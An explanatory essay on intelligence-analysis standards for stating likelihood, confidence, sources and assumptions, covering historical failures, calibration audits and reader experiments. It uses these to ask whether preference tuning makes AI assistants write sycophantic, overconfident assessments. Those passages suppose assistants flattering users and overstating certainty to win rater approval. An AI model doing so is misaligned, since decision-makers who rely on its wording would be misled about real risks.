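# Preference-tuned AI assistants and the expression of uncertainty in intelligence analysis

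## What intelligence standards ask for and how assistants are trained

Preference-tuned AI assistants are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that developers have trained partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Intelligence analysts turn incomplete, conflicting and sometimes deceptive information into assessments for a customer, the official or commander who will act on them. The customer usually cannot inspect the evidence and so relies heavily on the assessment's wording. A minister who reads that a neighbouring state "will" test a missile may call up reserves, but might wait if the assessment says a test is "likely".

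The question is whether training on people's preferences pushes assistants toward confident, reader-pleasing assessments, and whether such assessments breach the rules that intelligence services set for their analysts. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst recommends asking an assistant how likely an event is and comparing its answer with the analysts' finding. When the writer asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, it replied "Possible (30–50%)". That looks just like an analyst's estimate, but the figure doesn't show what evidence or reasoning supports it.

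### The rules for writing an assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and sets their common rules in numbered directives. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), covers the content and wording of assessments. Congress had demanded such standards in 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. ODNI also uses the standards to grade analysis, and evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's website. The same standards can be used to grade text that a machine has drafted.

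The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. The rule on political independence bars analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate for a particular audience or policy. An assistant could introduce much the same distortion without any political motive through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Of the nine standards, those on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives matter most for the wording of a judgment.

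Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe anything that affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access to the facts, the source's motives and the possibility that an adversary planted the story. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) sets out how to do this. Analysts add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source, and the endnote identifies the document precisely enough for a reader to find it. A "source descriptor" briefly explains the strengths or weaknesses of that source. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement", which weighs the sources together and notes which matter most, where they corroborate each other and where they conflict.

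Some detailed rules in ICD 206 are important when software does the drafting. Analysts must take their descriptors of intelligence sources from the source documents, and must flag and explain any substantial change. If an assistant changes "second-hand access" to "well placed" without flagging and explaining the change, the draft breaks this rule. Endnotes should also cite the most original usable source, so an assistant's summary of a report does not qualify.

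Uncertainty has two measures. Likelihood is how probable an event or claim is. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms on a fixed scale:

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
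| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and analysts who do mix them must add a disclaimer. The scale has no step for certainty in either direction. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief finds seven steps too many, proposes four, and complains that the scale forces people to think in increments of five percentage points. That last complaint is overstated, since the five middle steps are between 10 and 25 points wide. More worryingly, the analyst reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had drafted or edited used the framework. This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that human analysts follow the rule whenever assistants break it.

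The British probability yardstick also has seven steps, but it has gaps between them and no step for even odds. It is set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). A judgment of 65% is "likely" on both the American and British scales, but a judgment of 78% is "likely" on the American scale and falls into the gap below "highly likely" on the British one.

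Confidence needs to be measured separately from probability because two judgments can have the same probability but differ in how much new evidence could change them. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no further research will change that, so an analyst could give that figure with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a country's army might also put the chance of a coup at 50%, but one good report could move that figure to 10% or 90%. The two measures are still related, since thin evidence rarely justifies "almost certain".

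ICD 203 bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion between the two. "We have high confidence that a test is likely" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could easily think the probability is high, when the writer meant that there is good evidence for a probability of perhaps 60%. The directive contains no criteria for low, moderate or high confidence. PHIA does supply some, and asks analysts to consider the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is.

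Analysts must also distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The British version is a little softer. PHIA says analysts "may state" such an assumption, while ODNI says they "should".

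Finally, analysts should identify plausible alternative hypotheses and assess their likelihood, assumptions or implications for US interests. They should also identify indicators, observable developments that would make an alternative more or less likely. ODNI considers this analysis especially important when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious effects.

The directive also calls for a clear main message up front, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An assistant that answered every question with "it is hard to say" would therefore fail the standards too.

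### Have the standards changed?

Public records show no revision of ICD 203 in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community dates the directive's latest approval to June 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, lists early 2025 amendments to two personnel directives but none to ICD 203. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203 and ICD 206, under a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". That review could lead to a revision.

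Section 603 of S. 4615, a U.S. Senate bill, would write the standards in ICD 203 into law. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as codifying the directive and recommends passage, but the bill had not become law as of early December 2026. The section would change most of the directive's uses of "should" to "shall". Assessments that draw on several types of intelligence would have to include a section explaining their tradecraft, unless they were shorter than 300 words or written for the President's Daily Brief. Agency heads would have to develop measures of compliance and use them to evaluate individual performance.

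The bill keeps the likelihood scale by referring to ICD 203. It leaves out the rule on separate sentences and the warning against avoiding difficult judgments, though both would remain in the directive unless ODNI removed them.

Sourcing rules have changed a little more in response to AI. In December 2024 ODNI issued a supplement to ICD 206 on citing public and commercial information. Its reasons included the "increasing utility" of AI, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief wants the standards to also require analysts to document the data they gave an AI system, their prompts and their reasons for choosing a particular model.

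### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a program that predicts text. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it over enormous amounts of web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word or fragment that did come next.

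The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual word. On average, this penalty is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. If a phrase continues with the word "launch" in 65% of cases, the network minimizes its average penalty by assigning "launch" a probability of 65%. Developers call the product of this stage a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions.

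In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers continue the same predictive training on requests paired with good replies written by people or other models. The model learns the form of the replies as well as their content, so if the example replies state everything without qualification, the model will tend to do so too.

In preference tuning, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Developers often use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers by how much raters would probably like them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the choices.

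When raters choose between two answers, their choice reflects their impression at the time of reading. They usually work from written guidelines, which may well tell them to favour accuracy and honest doubt, and a diligent rater can look up the answer to a factual question. But raters cannot check a forecast this way, because the outcome is not yet known. If they favour a confident tone in such cases, which experiments would have to establish, the assistant will tend to become more confident.

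Developers also use verifiable-reward training, which involves no human preference. The model attempts a problem that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and receives a reward when the check succeeds. This method is harder to apply to intelligence questions. Nobody can check a forecast about the next six months until six months have passed, though developers can use past questions if the outcomes were not in the model's training text. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, the model scores best by giving the more probable answer. It gains nothing by adding that the probability is only 65%, so developers who want good probabilities have to score those too.

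In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages and publish few details, so it is hard to trace a finished assistant's tone to any one stage.

### One forecast, written twice

Take an invented state, Torvia. An analyst judges that there is a 65% chance that Torvia will test a missile within six months. The evidence is one human source and some satellite imagery. Here is the assessment as a confident paragraph:

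> Torvia will test a medium-range missile within the next six months. Preparations at the Keld test range are well advanced. The launch pad has been repaired, fuel trucks are on site, and the leadership has ordered the test. The test will strengthen Torvia's position in the autumn border talks and begin a more assertive phase in its missile programme.

And here it is to standard, leaving out the endnotes:

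> Torvia is likely to test a medium-range missile within the next six months. This is our first assessment of the subject. We have low confidence in this judgment because our one human source has indirect access and the satellite images fit more than one explanation. The source supplies goods to the Keld test range, and his past reports on deliveries there were accurate. In May he reported that range staff had orders to prepare a launch. He heard this from an engineer and did not see the orders. Images from 3 and 21 May show a repaired launch pad and newly arrived fuel trucks. We assume that the engineer was in a position to know about launch orders. If he was not, the images alone would support a roughly even chance of a test. It is unlikely that Torvia is instead preparing a real test that will slip beyond six months, and very unlikely that it is staging activity for foreign satellites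 before the autumn border talks. A notice closing the sea area east of the range would make a test within six months more likely, and the departure of the fuel trucks would make it less likely.

The versions differ on eight points:

| Point in the standards | Confident version | Version to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "will", which is not on the scale | "likely", meaning 55–80% |
| Analytic confidence | missing | low, with reasons, in a separate sentence |
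| Sources | missing | one man with second-hand knowledge; images with dates |
| Information and judgment | hearsay about an order appears as fact | report, assumption and conclusion are separate |
| Effect of a wrong assumption | missing | the likelihood drops to roughly even |
| Alternatives | missing | a delayed test; a bluff |
| Indicators | missing | a sea closure; the trucks leaving |
| Earlier analysis | missing | first assessment of the subject |

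The confident version opens with a clear message, connects the test to talks that the customer presumably cares about, and takes a few seconds to read. The directive also calls for these strengths, and the version written to standard is weaker on the implications of a test.

The version written to the standard also loses some information. The analyst estimated a 65% chance of a test within six months, a 22% chance of a delayed test and a 13% chance of a bluff. A reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell 65% from 56% or 79%. ICD 203 requires the words but does not forbid adding the number.

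Suppose a rater sees the two versions side by side, as in preference tuning. Nobody yet knows whether Torvia will launch, so the rater can judge only the text. Waiting six months for the outcome would not help much, because if the analyst's 65% estimate is right, the flat prediction will come true about two times in three and look like the better forecast each time.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Judging whether 65% was the right number requires a long run of forecasts rather than a single outcome.

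Suppose an analyst forecasts ten events, giving five of them a probability of 60% and the other five 80%. Three of the 60% events and four of the 80% events happen, which matches her probabilities, so she is perfectly calibrated. A colleague forecasts the same events but says 80% wherever she said 60%, and 100% wherever she said 80%. He puts the events in the same order of likelihood, so in that sense he knows as much as she does, but he is overconfident by 20 percentage points in each group. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. It is zero for her forecasts and 20 percentage points for his.

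Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Seven of the ten events happened, so someone who gave all ten a 70% chance would also have a calibration error of zero, but would have told the customer nothing about which events to prepare for.

An assistant produces two kinds of probability. Its stated confidence is the certainty it expresses to the reader in words or numbers. It also computes an internal probability for each possible next word. Either kind can be well calibrated while the other is not, and a customer who reads a finished assessment sees only the stated confidence.

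Ten forecasts are also far too few for a real test. Even if the analyst's 60% and 80% were the right probabilities and the events were independent, she would get exactly three and four hits only about one time in seven. A serious audit of people or models needs hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes.

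## The record of human analysts, from famous failures to forecast audits

Language models learn to write from human text, so an assistant could pick up overconfidence from it before preference tuning. Human analysts are also the natural comparison for a machine that drafts assessments. Their record consists of a few famous failures, which official inquiries and historians have documented closely, and a handful of audits that score many judgments at once. The failures show how a vague phrase or a hidden assumption can mislead a customer. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because assessments that turn out well do not lead to inquiries.

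### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies completed National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 29-51, a joint assessment for the government's most senior officials on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, what odds the drafters had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, whose answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

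Today the phrase would breach ICD 203's rule on likelihood terms, since it appears in neither permitted set. But the misunderstanding began among the board members, before any customer read the phrase. They had gone over the wording together and believed they agreed, but one of them thought an attack was four times as likely as another did. A vague phrase makes it easy for a committee to finish its work, which may be one reason such phrases survive.

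Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a scale. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then decided that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers:

| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
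| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

They kept "possible" for important matters on which analysts could give no odds, and banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Kent himself noticed that calling a 30% chance of something grave "improbable" makes it sound negligible, even though a customer needs to hear about it.

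Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others opposed it on principle, and Kent called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician". The poets thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss careful distinctions however hard the writer works at them. Kent accepted this but wrote that he deplored it. Experiments could test whether readers really miss such distinctions, but Kent offered none of his own.

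Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his associates. When the CIA later republished his essay, its editors noted that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail". The scale in ICD 203, introduced half a century later, does much of what he wanted.

Kent was equally critical of hedging. He complained that analysts who faced a difficult but feasible estimate would use "apparently", "seems" or "reportedly", which sound meaningful but commit the writer to nothing. He considered "reportedly" the worst, because analysts handle dozens of reports a day that range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. He put "serious possibility" in the same category.

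Analysts also wrote with flat certainty. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted how often 50 words appeared in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, appearing over 700 times. Some of these uses may belong to phrases such as "will probably", so the number of flat predictions may be lower.

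### "Fair chance"

On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, their evaluation of a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The military planners had put the odds at about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". President Kennedy took it as encouragement. In April, Castro's forces defeated the invaders at the Bay of Pigs within three days.

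"Fair chance" breaks the same rule as "serious possibility". The rest of the memorandum is better than its reputation. The Joint Chiefs disclosed that they based their view of the exiles' fighting ability on "second and third hand reports", and they asked for an independent team to inspect the force. They warned that supplies would run short against even moderate, determined resistance, and that ultimate success would require a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements. A modern evaluator would give them some credit for describing their sources and assumptions. But the warnings are scattered among seventeen conclusions, the last of which begins "Despite the shortcomings" and then gives the "fair chance" judgment.

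The wording was not solely to blame for what happened. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the plan under evaluation centred on the port of Trinidad, and the planners later moved the landing.

### The assumption behind the 1973 surprise

Before the Yom Kippur war, Israeli military intelligence held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In the autumn of 1973, analysts watched both armies mass on the borders and explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. They assessed war as being of "low probability", and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The assessment was clear, so vague wording had little to do with the failure.

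Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did not need the bombers because he planned only a limited advance across the Suez Canal, under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the intelligence chiefs for clinging to the assumption, which became known as "the conception".

ICD 203's rule on assumptions would have required the analysts to tell ministers that the troops on the canal pointed to war if Egypt was willing to fight without new bombers. The standard on alternatives would have called for a second hypothesis and indicators to tell the two apart. An editor who checked only the probability words would have found nothing to correct.

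US analysts also failed to foresee the attack, and their agencies responded by trying to make devil's advocacy a regular part of analysis. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a history published in 2026, traces many current standards to reforms of the 1970s. He argues that many of those reforms disappeared and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war.

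### The Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq combined nearly all of these faults. One of its key judgments was that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies also wrote that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

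In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that most of the key judgments about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Its chairman, Pat Roberts, said the agencies had also failed to explain the uncertainties adequately, according to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The committee also described "groupthink", which the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) summarizes as CIA analysts' inability to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons, which it had.

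The biological weapons judgment relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him, and US officers could not question him before the war. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported that doubts about him had circulated inside the CIA but had not reached the readers who needed them. The source descriptor that ICD 206 now requires would have had to mention that the United States had no direct access to him, and a source summary statement would have had to explain how much the judgment depended on one man.

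The estimate had caveats, including a list of confidence levels and dissents from some agencies. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. But the drafters set the bureau's main dissent apart at the end of the key judgments, after the majority's conclusions. The confidence levels didn't help either. They do little good if the writer has not questioned the evidence, and the agencies declared high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes.

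Most people never saw even these caveats. On 4 October 2002 the CIA published a White Paper based on the classified estimate. In *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, Priest (2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the public paper exaggerated and distorted what the CIA had told Congress days earlier. In several places it changed "we judge that Iraq" to a plain statement about Iraq, and it left out the names of the dissenting agencies. It also kept the classified version's guess at the size of the chemical stockpile but omitted the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about it. Much of the added alarm came from shortening and smoothing the text, which required no invented evidence.

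The public could not compare the two versions until after the invasion. According to the National Security Archive (2004), the White House released an extract of the classified estimate in July 2003, and the CIA released a further version in June 2004.

### Too many probabilities in 2011

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers gave him numerical probabilities, as Kent would have wished. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects accounts of their estimates. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, the agency's deputy director Michael Morell at 60%, most of the others at about 80%, and a few at 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

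Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have had a single figure. Suppose you win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two urns, one 40% red and the other 80%, and you cannot tell which is which. Your chance of winning is the average, 60%, and knowing the spread gives you no reason to bet differently. Similarly, a president who has to act now needs one combined probability. The spread matters when he could wait, because it may indicate how far new evidence would move the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report that potential movement separately, as a better defined kind of confidence.

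The arithmetic is sound, but the estimates need to be weighted. A plain average treats the leader of the hunt and a sceptical outsider as equally well informed, and people who have read the same files do not give independent estimates. Obama would still have needed to know why they disagreed. They disagreed partly because of the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons. Morell had lived through it, and later recalled telling the president that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in Abbottabad.

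Obama's own conclusion is unclear. In an interview broadcast by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation", and Friedman and Zeckhauser report that he settled on about 50/50. *The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, disputes this reading and interprets him as meaning that he had to decide without knowing.

The advisers broke no rule on likelihood terms. The standard on confidence applies most closely, because the president needed the reasons for the spread in their estimates more than another number. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome doesn't prove that 95% was the best estimate.

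### Pressure to please the customer

Kent described how customers pressure analysts who admit ignorance. In his example, a planner wants to know the number and performance of China's long-range missiles several years ahead. When the analysts reply that they can't estimate this, he flatters them as the experts and says it would be a pity to have to ask people who know less. The analysts then accept the task "with grave reservations". The planner doesn't ask for a particular answer, but a customer who takes his questions to whoever will answer them still rewards confident answers.

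The Iraq inquiries looked for evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments, and mostly didn't find it. Roberts announced that his committee had "found no evidence" that politics or pressure caused the exaggerations. The committee's senior Democrat, John Rockefeller, and two colleagues disagreed, writing in an appendix to the report that officials had worked under intense pressure as the administration made its case for war. The WMD Commission found no analyst who said that political pressure had changed a judgment, but it described a climate that discouraged doubts about the conventional view. The commission also harshly criticized the daily reports for the president, which it found more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. To the commission, they seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep an important reader interested.

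These findings can all be true. An inquiry that asks analysts whether anyone pressured them will miss any influence they did not notice, such as a sense of which drafts are well received. That possibility is not proof, though, since many foreign intelligence services with no stake in pleasing the White House also believed that Iraq had weapons.

Customers can exaggerate intelligence on their own. According to the Congressional Record, Rockefeller told the Senate in June 2008 that the committee had later found that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* notes that some of the administration's inaccurate claims did not come from the intelligence agencies' judgments.

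The argument about politicisation has returned under President Trump. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) contends that intelligence officers are learning to keep quiet because of firings and the loss of security clearances. Critics often cite the dismissal of the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025. Weeks earlier, the council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, a judgement that undercut the president's legal grounds for deporting alleged members.

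In 2025, however, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, presented the dismissals as a way to end politicisation by career officials. That August she revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of offences that included manipulating intelligence and violating tradecraft standards. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, released a review of the January 2017 assessment of Russian election interference. The reviewers concluded that the CIA and FBI should not have claimed high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Trump win, but they did not overturn the broader finding of Russian interference. A bipartisan Senate report had found in 2020 that the analysts faced no political pressure over their conclusions.

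*When Warning Loses to Permission*, a Just Security opinion article on the 2026 war with Iran, complicates the critics' case. Its writer had predicted that the agencies would start telling the president what he wanted to hear. The writer now concludes from the public record that they did warn him about Iran's ability to retaliate and the risk to shipping, and that he preferred advisers and a foreign leader who made the war sound easy. The article still describes staff cuts, extra layers of review and the removal of leaders as pressure on analysts to agree.

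Each side accuses the other of bending assessments to suit a customer. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because most of the assessments and nearly all of the drafts are secret. The dismissals are public and give analysts an obvious reason for caution, but only the drafts would show whether the wording changed.

### What the audits found

All these faults predate AI assistants, most by decades. To find out whether they are typical, someone has to score ordinary forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, using 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts came from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had recorded a numerical probability for each forecast in internal versions of the reports, and two experts from outside the unit judged what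 had happened.

The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. A stricter measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They were very good at discrimination, meaning they gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't.

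Their main error was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds of each of the unit's forecasts to the power of 2.2 cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. For example, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or about 92%. They chose the power to fit these same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones, and they warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own records.

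The analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy makers. That is surprising, because people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this, since the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical customers. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply playing safe.

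An obvious objection is that the questions were easy. In an article for Policy Options, one of the auditors concedes that it is "difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time". The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts and found the same underconfidence. It also found that the analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments as on other forecasts, which is hard to explain if easy questions were raising their overall score.

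The exclusions are more troubling. About 16% of the unit's straightforward forecasts had no number, because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might" that were too vague to translate into a probability. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too imprecise for the experts to decide whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes found that counting the vague forecasts as 50% would still give a good Brier score of 0.097. But a customer who reads "might" has learned almost nothing, so the audit leaves out some of the worst hedging. It also leaves out judgments about the present, so it would not have included "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons."

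American evidence is thinner and mixed. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US estimates and found that they were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasting questions drawn from US intelligence reports and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Most of those reports contained no numbers, so five other analysts inferred the probabilities from the text. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and found that these inferences closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The reports appeared more accurate when the reader was a better forecaster, which shows how hard it is to evaluate vague assessments.

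The strongest evidence of overconfidence comes from surveys. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them students at defence colleges, to estimate the chances that various statements were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. About two thirds of those he scored would have done better by answering 50% to everything. On average, they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Results were similar whether they gave their estimates in words or numbers, and for both forecasts and questions of fact.

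Friedman also found that the officials were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points for statements they were confident were true. He recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses.

These respondents answered survey questions quickly, without colleagues, sources or editors, and nearly three quarters of them were serving military officers. The Canadian forecasts were finished work that regional specialists wrote and managers reviewed. So the studies don't contradict each other. Expertise and review may turn overconfident first impressions into cautious reports, but different people answered different questions, and neither study can isolate the cause of the difference.

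Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Some analysts quoted by MITRE, a non-profit research organization, object that a focus on accuracy distracts from the real purpose of helping policy makers understand their options, and that an analyst who waits to be confident will warn too late. The point about warnings is a good one, but an analyst who thinks an event is only 20% likely can still warn early and state that probability.

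Underconfidence also does harm. If an analyst says 75% when the evidence supports 92%, a minister may put off a worthwhile precaution. Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence, because overconfidence hides the risk of error. Still, making forecasts more confident would have improved the Canadian unit's calibration, up to a point, and would have made the calibration of Friedman's officials even worse. Whether the same change harms an AI assistant therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the model was to begin with.

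## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and confidence levels

Since Kent asked his colleagues what they meant by "serious possibility", researchers have asked thousands of people similar questions about many phrases under controlled conditions. Their experiments measure how readers interpret forecasts, which the forecast audits do not. This matters because customers act on the probability they take from the text, which can be very different from the one the analyst meant.

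### One word, many probabilities

In the best-known experiment, about two dozen NATO officers read sentences with probability phrases and gave a number for each phrase. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases. The sample was small, but these officers were used to reading intelligence reports, so they should have agreed more than most people would. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits the experiment to Kent, though Scott Barclay and colleagues published it in a 1977 handbook on decision analysis.

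In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies of this kind and calculated an average reading for each phrase. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, list some of these averages, which match ICD 203 only in part:

| Term | Average reading | Range in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 86% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% |
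| Likely | 69% | 55–80% |
| Even chance | 50% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 16% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 5–20% |

Readers hardly distinguished "almost certain" from "very likely", which the directive treats as separate steps. Their average reading of "unlikely" fell inside the directive's range for "very unlikely". An analyst who writes that a coup is "unlikely", meaning a 40% chance, has followed the directive, but the average reader in these studies would take the chance to be below 20%.

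### Does printing the range help?

Readers also misjudge what probability words mean in climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate research, uses a scale on which "likely" means more than 66% and "unlikely" less than 33%. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from its reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one of these studies the average answers were 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". Only 21% of best guesses fell inside the official range when readers saw the words alone. Giving them a table of the ranges didn't help (19%), and printing the range beside the word raised the figure only to 30%. Part of the reason is that the IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is officially both "likely" and "very likely".

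Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used people's answers to work out which range for each probability word would produce the most agreement. The resulting climate scale performed better than the IPCC's. They then applied the method to intelligence, with a small group of Canadian analysts and a second group in Britain, and found that the analysts' use of the words did not match the official scales. A scale built this way would be easier to learn, but readers would still disagree around the average.

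Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 scale itself, which has no overlaps. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. One was a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four formats:

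| What the reader saw | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 59% | 32% |
| Word with a link to the scale | 64% | 39% |
| Word with the range on mouse-over | 65% | 40% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

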